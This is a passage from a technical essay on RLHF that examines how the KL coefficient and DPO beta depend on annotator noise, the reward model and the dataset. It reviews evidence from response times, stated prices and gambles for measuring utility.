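The same work also reports that the best beta falls as noise in the reference policy rises. The researchers added low-quality responses to the starting model's training data and left the preference pairs unchanged. With a starting model trained entirely on poor reviews, beta = 0.01 worked better than 0.1. There is less reason to stay close to a worse starting model, regardless of who labelled the comparisons.

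### Reusing DPO settings on a second dataset

Mahadik and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on transfer. They used DPO to train Qwen3 models of five sizes on 258,622 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset from the Olmo team. Separately, they trained the same starting models on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. On both datasets they tried nine combinations of learning rate (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and beta (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04).

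Each setting's score is an average over eleven standardised benchmarks. Four are chat tests marked by a language model, and the other seven check skills such as mathematics and following instructions. To measure the cost of reusing a setting, the researchers calculate its regret on the new dataset:

regret = (best score − score of the reused setting) / (best score − worst score).

A regret of 0 means the reused setting is also the best of the nine on the new dataset, and 1 means it is the worst.

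| Model size | Best on Dolci (learning rate in millionths, beta) | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on either dataset was the worst on the other. Each setting was trained with only one seed, so some of the rankings may be due to chance. But if the two datasets' rankings were unrelated, the best setting on one would be the worst on the other only about one time in nine, and here it was the worst in all four cases.

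Regret doesn't show how far apart the best and worst settings are. On Dolci, in a larger grid for the 4B model, they were about 295 Elo points apart on a chat rating, which corresponds to the best model winning about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The whole gain from DPO was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model weaker than it had been before DPO.

The grid is too narrow to locate the best values, which may lie outside it. Every winner on Dolci has the smallest beta tested, and every winner on UltraFeedback has the largest learning rate. Four of the five UltraFeedback winners also have the largest beta. Mahadik and colleagues warn against treating any of these values as defaults.

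### One set of labels, two reward models

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that the best KL coefficient also depended on the reward model. They used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model based on Llama 2, with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. After pilot runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, they chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger one. As the coefficient was lowered, overall performance fell sharply with the smaller reward model and fell less with the larger one.

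The paper's explanation is that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise, so the policy can safely move further from the reference model. Annotator noise can't be the reason, because both reward models learned from the same UltraFeedback labels.

Reward scale is a possible cause, since they didn't normalise the scores. But larger networks probably have larger reward gaps, which would need a larger coefficient, and they found the opposite. Their explanation therefore seems more likely, although they don't report the spread of the scores. In the model with fitting errors, a better reward model has a smaller q and therefore a smaller best lambda.

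They also say that reward models can have very different output ranges and that their PPO runs were "quite robust to such variation". The formula for the optimal policy implies that the range should matter a great deal. A likely reason for the robustness is that their runs made only one pass over the prompts and stopped well short of the optimum.

The best coefficient also depended on the test. On AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, the lowest coefficient did best, probably because the reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences. The same coefficient lowered mathematics scores.

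In another part of the study, Ivison and colleagues used DPO to compare 14 preference datasets, ranging from 6,949 to 500,000 examples. They tuned beta and the learning rate on two of them and used the result, a beta of 0.01, for all 14. UltraFeedback, one of the two used for tuning, ranked first. If the best beta varies between datasets as much as the Qwen3 results suggest, the ranking may partly reflect how well the chosen beta suited each dataset.

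### Why the failures don't point to noise

By the rescaling rule, the move from beta = 0.01 on Dolci to 0.04 on UltraFeedback would mean that UltraFeedback's labels had a quarter of the noise of Dolci's. This isn't impossible, since a pair with 95% agreement at UltraFeedback's noise level would have 68% at Dolci's. But the two sets of runs also differed in several other ways.

The runs differed in length, with about 2,031 steps on Dolci and about 469 on UltraFeedback. For the 8B and 14B models, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is almost the same on both datasets (0.0020 and 0.0019), so the higher learning rate on UltraFeedback may simply make up for the shorter run. This doesn't explain the results for the two smallest models, which did best with the same learning rate on both datasets. Beta and the learning rate also interact, so the best beta might have changed because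 the learning rate did.

Response length may also affect whether a tuned beta carries over to another dataset. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so if responses are twice as long, the same change per token doubles the policy margin, and half the beta gives the same loss. Mahadik and colleagues truncated the combined prompt and response at 4,096 tokens on Dolci and 2,048 on UltraFeedback.

The best beta also depends on the source of the responses. In *β-DPO*, Wu and colleagues found that a high beta did worse than a low one, but did better when they changed only the rejected responses, replacing them with a weak model's.

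Settings also fail to transfer when the labels stay the same. Mahadik and colleagues applied the 1.7B model's best setting on Dolci to the 4B model on the same dataset, and the regret was 1.00. Changing the loss can also shift the best beta. *GAW-PO* (2026) found that ordinary DPO did best at a beta of about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below it. Its method, which reduces the push against some tokens in rejected responses, kept improving as beta fell, and at 0.002 it beat the best DPO result.

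Across published studies, the best beta varies far more than annotator noise could plausibly explain. *TrueBrief* (2026) chose 0.5 for training a small model to write faithful summaries, 50 times the value Ivison and colleagues used. If this noise were the only difference between the studies, annotators who agreed 95% of the time in one would agree 51.5% of the time in the other.

Some of these optima are also barely better than the other values tested. In *TrueBrief*, faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.634 to 0.651 for betas between 0.2 and 0.7, with no clear trend. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, betas from 0.1 to 0.5 gave paraphrase-detection accuracies between 89.69% and 89.75%. With about 40,000 test questions, chance could produce differences of that size. Beta made almost no difference in that task even though the preferences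 contained hardly any noise, since the preferred response was always the correct label.

### An experiment that would isolate noise

Testing whether the best coefficient follows 1/T would require changing T while keeping everything else the same. Gao and colleagues already had a fixed set of pairs, known utilities and a simulated annotator with an adjustable temperature, so the test would only require the additional step of sweeping beta separately at each temperature.

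One could label the same pairs at T = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and train on each set of labels at seven betas, doubling from 0.0125 to 0.8. The range has to be wide because the rule predicts an eightfold change in the best beta. With three learning rates and three seeds, this comes to 252 runs. Mahadik and colleagues used 52 GPU-hours for nine runs of their smallest model on UltraFeedback, so training at that size would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 8,454 for their own DPO runs.

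Under the rescaling rule, the best values of beta should fall on a line with a slope of −1 when log beta is plotted against log T. If errors in the learned reward matter, the line should flatten at high temperatures and then turn upwards. Repeating the experiment with ten independent labels per pair would reduce those errors without changing T, so the slope should move back towards −1. If the best beta stayed the same at every temperature even with many labels, something other than noise, perhaps the length of training, would be determining it.

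### Moving a coefficient to a new dataset

Until someone runs that experiment, the rescaling rule is best used to choose where a search begins. The developer doesn't need to know T for this. They can train a reward model on each dataset with the same network, loss and number of steps, since all three affect the scale of the scores. They then sample several reference-policy responses to each prompt, score them, subtract each prompt's mean and calculate the standard deviation. The starting value is

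new lambda = old lambda · (new standard deviation / old standard deviation).

If the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.0, a lambda of 0.05 becomes 0.033. When only T has changed and the reward models are accurate, this adjustment is exactly the rescaling rule. When the spread of utilities has changed too, the adjustment keeps the KL divergence about the same, by a lemma that Wu and colleagues cite. Fitting errors widen the spread of a noisy reward, so the starting lambda is larger than the rule alone would give, which is safer than one that is too small.

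The same ratio can set the starting beta for DPO, but this requires training reward models that DPO doesn't otherwise need. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model in about 10 hours, compared with three days for a PPO run.

Statistics of the reference policy can't replace tuning on the new dataset. To match beta to the strength of the preference signal, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) calculates the difference in log-probability between the two responses in each pair under the reference policy. It then sets three betas at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of these differences, divided by their median. But dividing by the median makes the middle beta almost exactly 1 for any dataset, and doubling every difference leaves all three betas unchanged. The calculation also ignores which response won, so the annotators' choices don't affect the betas.

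After a short run at the starting value, the developer can compare the KL divergence per token with that of the earlier successful run and adjust lambda or beta if the two differ greatly. The developer still needs to search over beta and the learning rate together to make the final choice. Mahadik and colleagues found that about 30% of a run is usually enough to narrow the choice of settings. For the 4B model on Dolci, the setting that ranked first after 600 of 2,031 steps also ranked first at the end. For the 14B model, the correlation between the rankings at that point and at the end was only 0.63, so it is safer to continue several candidates.

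They recommend judging the candidates on several downstream tests, because picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.53. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, they advise extending the grid before trusting that setting. The compute for such a search is small compared with the harm a bad setting can do. Training the 14B model with all nine settings on UltraFeedback took 165 GPU-hours.

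## What further information could separate utility from noise?

Gao and colleagues knew their annotator's noise temperature because they had programmed the annotator. To learn a person's temperature T, a developer needs information besides the person's choices, such as known utilities for a task, the time each choice took, or a price in an outside unit like money. Each source depends on an assumption that the developer can't check using comparisons.

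### Judging by a known reward

If a developer tells annotators exactly how to score responses, the utility gaps are known and T is the only unknown. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* fits it by maximum likelihood. For comparisons, let d be the known gap in favour of the response the annotator picked, which is negative if the annotator picked the worse one. The fitted T is the value that maximises

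sum over comparisons of log sigmoid(d / T).

When every pair has the same utility gap, T is that gap divided by the log-odds of annotators picking the better response. For a gap of 2 units, T is 2 if annotators pick the better response 73% of the time and 1 if they pick it 88% of the time.

The experiments used only 20 answers per fit, five for each of four known rewards, so the fitted T is rough. If each answer has an 88% chance of being right, the standard error of 1/T is about 35%, and one annotator in 13 will make no mistakes, which gives a fitted T of zero. A thousand answers would cut the standard error to about 5%. Pairs that annotators get right about 92% of the time are the most informative, because easier pairs produce too few mistakes and harder ones are close to coin flips at almost any T.

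In simulated grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares a robot crossed, fitting T produced much better learned rewards than assuming T = 1 when the annotators were very noisy, and did nearly as well as using the true T. Assuming too little noise did more harm than assuming too much. If an annotator picks the worse of two options that differ by 2 units of reward, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 12% at T = 1 but only 0.03% at T = 0.25, where one mistake therefore counts as overwhelming evidence against the true reward. This matters when the learner chooses from a fixed list of candidate rewards, as it did here. A reward model that can freely rescale its scores would compensate for the wrong T.

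The study also tested seven people. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, and the researchers fitted T on four rewards before learning the fifth. Fitting T helped with demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls. It did no better than T = 1 with comparisons, because people made very few mistakes.

### From a known task to open-ended text

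For open-ended text, annotators could judge answers by a rubric, such as one point off for each factual error, and the developer could fit T in rubric points. To use that T for other judgments, such as whether a condolence letter is tactful, the developer has to assume that the same annotators make mistakes of the same size there, measured in the same points. There's little reason to expect this, because counting factual errors is a different task from weighing tact against honesty, and "half a rubric point of tact" has no agreed meaning.

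The grid-world simulations already show transfer failing in a milder case, where only the reward changed and the task and demonstrator stayed the same. The T fitted to short-sighted simulated demonstrators stayed much the same across rewards, but it varied far more for those that overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The researchers also note that they had to get a person to internalise a reward function, which is harder with a long rubric than with coloured squares.

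A calibration task is more convincing for comparing annotators. If one person's fitted T is twice another's on the same rubric, the first person is probably noisier on ordinary work too, although comparisons on shared pairs already give that ratio.

### Drift, noise and a boundary

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for choices between two options, describes this as a noisy running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and moves towards A at an average rate v, the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down. The person picks A when the total reaches a boundary at plus a, and B when it reaches minus a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for s = 1. With s kept in, they become

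P(annotator picks A) = sigmoid(2av / s²)

mean time = (a / v) · (2P − 1), where P is the probability above.

When v is zero, the mean time is a²/s². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If the drift equals the utility gap, the noise temperature is T = s² / (2a). A cautious annotator, who waits for more evidence (a larger a), therefore has a lower noise temperature and takes longer.

Choices alone determine only the combination av/s². Measuring the mean time as well gives v/a, which equals (2P − 1) divided by the mean time. These two quantities together separate strength of preference (v) from caution (a), as the first two rows of the table show.

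| Drift v | Boundary a | Diffusion noise s | Noise temperature T | Share picking A | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

Compared with the annotators in the first row, those in the second have preferences half as strong and are twice as cautious. They make the same choices but take four times as long.

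The third row doubles v, a and s from the first row. The choices and the full distribution of response times stay the same, because the path of the evidence and both boundaries also double. Utility and T have both doubled, and comparisons can't detect that joint rescaling either. Response times therefore identify v/s and a/s, but someone still has to choose s. Psychologists use different values. *Semantic influences on object detection* describes setting s to 1 as typical and interprets the drift as a signal-to-noise ratio, while *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* fixes s at 0.1. A drift of 0.3 under the second convention is equivalent to a drift of 3 under the first.

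### What slow choices can't distinguish

Choosing one s for a whole dataset would still be a large improvement on comparisons, which leave a separate scale for every prompt. If s is the same for every prompt, a developer can compare the drift on the bug fix with the drift on the drug question.

Response times could show whether annotators hurried, but not whether a low drift means a small utility gap. With s = 1, hurried annotators with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 0.25 would produce the drug question's 62% majority in 0.06 minutes on average. Careful annotators with a drift of 0.25 and a boundary of 1 would produce the same majority in 0.98 minutes on average. The drift of 0.25 could mean that the answers are almost equally good, or that one of them is dangerous and the annotators don't know enough pharmacology to tell which. The choices and response times would be the same in either case.

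An obvious spelling mistake causes the reverse error. It hardly matters, but people spot it at once and agree about it, so it produces a high drift. The drift measures how easily an annotator can tell two answers apart.

### Weaker assumptions about time

The drift-diffusion model assumes a specific shape for the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, ask what response times reveal without such an assumption. They start from the fact that if the errors can have any distribution, choices alone don't even show which option a person prefers. For example, if someone picks A 60% of the time, the utility difference might usually favour A slightly but occasionally favour B by a lot, so that B is better on average.

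Response times can rule this out if larger utility differences in either direction lead to faster choices, because a few strong preferences for B would then show up as very quick choices of B. Suppose a proportion P of choices, more than half, favor A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has at least as high a utility as B if, at every moment, the fraction of B choices already made is at most P/(1 − P) times the fraction of A choices already made. For a 60% majority, that factor is 1.5.

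If errors are symmetric, response times can also help show which of two options a person prefers when nobody has compared them directly. If a person picks C over A 75% of the time and C over B 60% of the time, the times to compare are the time by which one third of the choices of C over A were complete and the time by which two thirds of the choices of C over B were complete. These fractions are (1 − P)/P, where P is the probability of choosing C. If the first time is longer, C's utility exceeds A's by less than it exceeds B's, so the person prefers A to B. These results concern only the order of options and of the gaps between them, so they don't fix a unit either.

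### Response times in preference learning

Sawarni and colleagues use response times to learn rewards from fewer comparisons. This helps most when preferences are clear. Raising agreement from 99% to 99.9% changes about one choice in a hundred, but it shortens the mean response time by a third if the decision boundary is fixed. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the true reward when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are added.

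Their largest test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. Adding response times clearly lowered the error, but the simulated data fitted the model by construction.

When the boundary a is unknown, Sawarni and colleagues' method recovers the reward divided by a. In simulations with 2,000 training pairs, it reduced the utility lost through wrong picks on new pairs by 14% to 20%. They consider this scaled reward sufficient for standard uses of human feedback. It is sufficient for ranking responses, but KL-regularised training depends on the scale. Doubling the annotators' caution doubles a reward learned from choices but halves the reward this method recovers, so with this method a fixed lambda would hold the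 policy closer to the reference when annotators are more careful. Multiplying the two estimates cancels a and leaves (v/s)², up to a constant.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates the boundary itself. Extremely fast choices become rarer as the boundary moves away, at a rate that hardly depends on the drift, so a can be estimated from their frequency. A second formula turns each choice and its time into an estimate of the drift that is right on average, even if every annotator judges only one pair and preferences differ. For the mixed group of careful and random annotators, it would recover the average log-odds of 1.47 instead of the pooled 0.97. With s set to 1, Echenique and colleagues conclude that response times determine both the boundary and the utility scale.

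Their test on human data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. They aimed to recover the average weights that people put on money and delay. With 5,000 choices, their method's cosine similarity to the target (1 is a perfect match) reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a Bradley-Terry fit. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the weight vector, so this test doesn't show whether the method gets the scale right.

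Response times would be harder to use for text because annotators have to read before they decide. Echenique and colleagues show that even a constant reading time makes their basic boundary estimate grow without limit. They can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but delays that vary remain an unsolved problem. At 250 words a minute, reading a pair of 50-word answers takes 24 seconds and reading a pair of 500-word answers takes four minutes. This variation could easily exceed the differences in deciding time. Annotators also vary in how cautious they are, and in that case the estimate settles on the lowest boundary in the group. Accidental clicks, which are very fast, would presumably lower it further.

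*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by response speed within groups, such as the work of one annotator, and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to those answered faster. It does not model the response times themselves. On simulated data, it performed as well as the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

They then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations for each pair. Response times did poorly. The workers had also rated how strong their preferences were, assessed several qualities separately and written justifications, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the time spent choosing. Sorting by how much the four annotators agreed worked much better, gaining 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model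 benchmark. Sorting by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") gained 0.6 points, which could be chance.

Agreement among annotators is itself choice data, so the signal that worked best on real text can't help to separate utility from T.

### Putting a price on an answer

Economists who want a unit for utility often add a price to the options. Suppose annotators can have answer B for free or answer A for a fee. If they value money linearly, each extra dollar in the fee lowers the log-odds of picking A by the same amount, the utility of a dollar divided by T.

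| | Log-odds of A when free | Log-odds of A at $1 | T in dollars | Utility gap in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators | 2 | 1 | $1 | $2 |
| Hurried annotators | 1 | 0.5 | $2 | $2 |

Both groups would stop preferring A at a fee of $2, so the utility gap between the answers is the same for both, and the hurried group is twice as noisy. The gap could also be measured in the seconds a user would wait for the better answer. Either way, comparing the groups assumes that a dollar or a second matters equally to everyone. If a dollar meant half as much to the hurried group, their utility gap would be half as large and their T would be the same as the careful group's.

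In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs taken from Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena. Stating a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than picking the better answer. If the errors in stated prices average out to zero, collecting more prices brings the estimate closer to the true gap in utility, whereas noise in choices shrinks the fitted gap however many choices are collected.

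Their argument for prices concerns trade-offs between prompts. Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice might both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so a reward model would treat them as equally important. To test whether prices do better, they built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts and asked annotators which model they preferred overall. Training on prices chose the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on prices was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

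The gains were smaller with a full-size language model. Training on prices and DPO both favoured the preferred answer in about 51% of held-out pairs. When the pairs were weighted by price, training on prices scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on matters of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the models won 5.9% and 3.8% of comparisons with GPT-4.

Annotators didn't have to pay the prices they stated, and they may have named sums they wouldn't spend. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, so someone who states $4 and $1 counts the same as someone who states $40 and $10. This corrects for annotators who exaggerate all their prices by the same factor, but it also means that dollars are no longer a common unit across annotators. The ratios between an annotator's prices for different prompts remain, and comparisons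 can't provide those.

A stated price still mixes the importance of the question with the annotator's confidence in the answer. If a correct drug answer is worth $100 more than a wrong one, and an annotator is 62% sure that A is correct, the expected benefit of choosing A over B is 0.62 · $100 − 0.38 · $100, or $24.

### Gambles between answers

Gambles measure utility without money. Suppose an annotator is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.7 and C otherwise. Under expected utility theory,

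u(B) = 0.7 · u(A) + 0.3 · u(C),

so the gap between B and C is 70% of the gap between A and C. This suits RLHF particularly well. A language model samples its answers, so choosing a policy means choosing a gamble over answers, and the training objective averages the reward over that gamble. The gaps that matter for the average are those that gambles reveal, and log-odds need not be proportional to them.

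Gambles don't fix the unit of utility, because doubling all three utilities preserves the indifference. To fix it, the developer would have to choose two anchor outcomes, such as a harmless refusal and a perfect answer, and define the difference in utility between them as 1. This unit would be comparable across prompts only if the anchors were worth the same on every prompt. Annotators would also have to read three answers instead of two and weigh probabilities, which most people handle badly. Whitfill and Slocum leave choices between lotteries to future work.

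### How much utility is a nat worth?

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, and a developer knew every utility in dollars and that T = $1, the annotations would not indicate what the effective KL coefficient should be. That coefficient, lambda times T, is measured in dollars per nat of KL divergence. Annotators can put a dollar value on a better answer, but KL divergence is a property of the whole distribution of answers, and no annotator sees it.

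In Whitfill and Slocum's version of DPO, stated prices do not determine beta. For a stated price w, the method minimises (beta · Delta − w)², so the ideal policy margin Delta is w/beta. A price of $2 gives a margin of 20 at beta = 0.1 and 10 at beta = 0.2.

One could treat the exchange rate as a choice about risk. A short derivation makes this precise. Let e(y) be the amount by which the developer overestimates the utility of response y. Expected utility minus lambda · T · KL is exactly the lowest true utility that a policy could have if e may be anything that satisfies

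average of exp(e(y) / (lambda · T)) over the reference policy's responses ≤ 1.

In the worst case, the largest errors are on the responses whose probability has risen most during training. The condition also limits how much any one response can be overrated, to lambda · T · log(1/q) for a response that the reference policy gives with probability q. If lambda · T is $0.10 per nat, the penalty covers an error of up to $0.23 on a response that the reference policy gives one time in ten, and up to $1.38 on one that it gives one time in a million. Whether $1.38 is enough depends on what a bad answer could cost. Two developers with the same data and T could reasonably choose different coefficients if one is building a tool that drafts birthday messages and the other a tool that answers questions about medicines.

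The alternative is to derive the exchange rate from the reward model's expected error, which requires no assumption about attitudes to risk. For example, the reward model might predict that a policy at 10 nats is $2.00 better than the reference, when the gain measured from fresh judgements is $1.50. At 20 nats, the figures might be $2.80 and $1.80. The overstatement then grows by $0.05 per nat, so subtracting $0.05 per nat from the predicted gain gives the expected true gain. The effective coefficient should therefore be $0.05, which means a lambda of 0.05 if T is $1 and 0.025 if T is $2.

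How much of a penalty the error justifies depends on how the error grows with KL divergence. In the bell-curve model with fitting errors unrelated to utility, the overstatement grows only with the square root of the divergence, and the true gain never falls as lambda shrinks. Expected error alone would then justify no penalty, and the best lambda in that model was above zero only because the model also assumed that each nat of divergence does some harm. To find out how the error grows in practice, the developer has to measure the overstatement at several divergences, using judges who can see the errors that the original annotators missed.

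An average also doesn't show how the error is distributed. An average overstatement of $0.50 could be $0.50 on every response, or $5,000 on one response in 10,000. The expected-error rule gives the same coefficient for both, and a sample of 1,000 fresh judgements would miss the $5,000 error nine times out of ten. Measured error can set a minimum for the coefficient, but how much to add to guard against errors too rare to measure depends on how much risk is acceptable.
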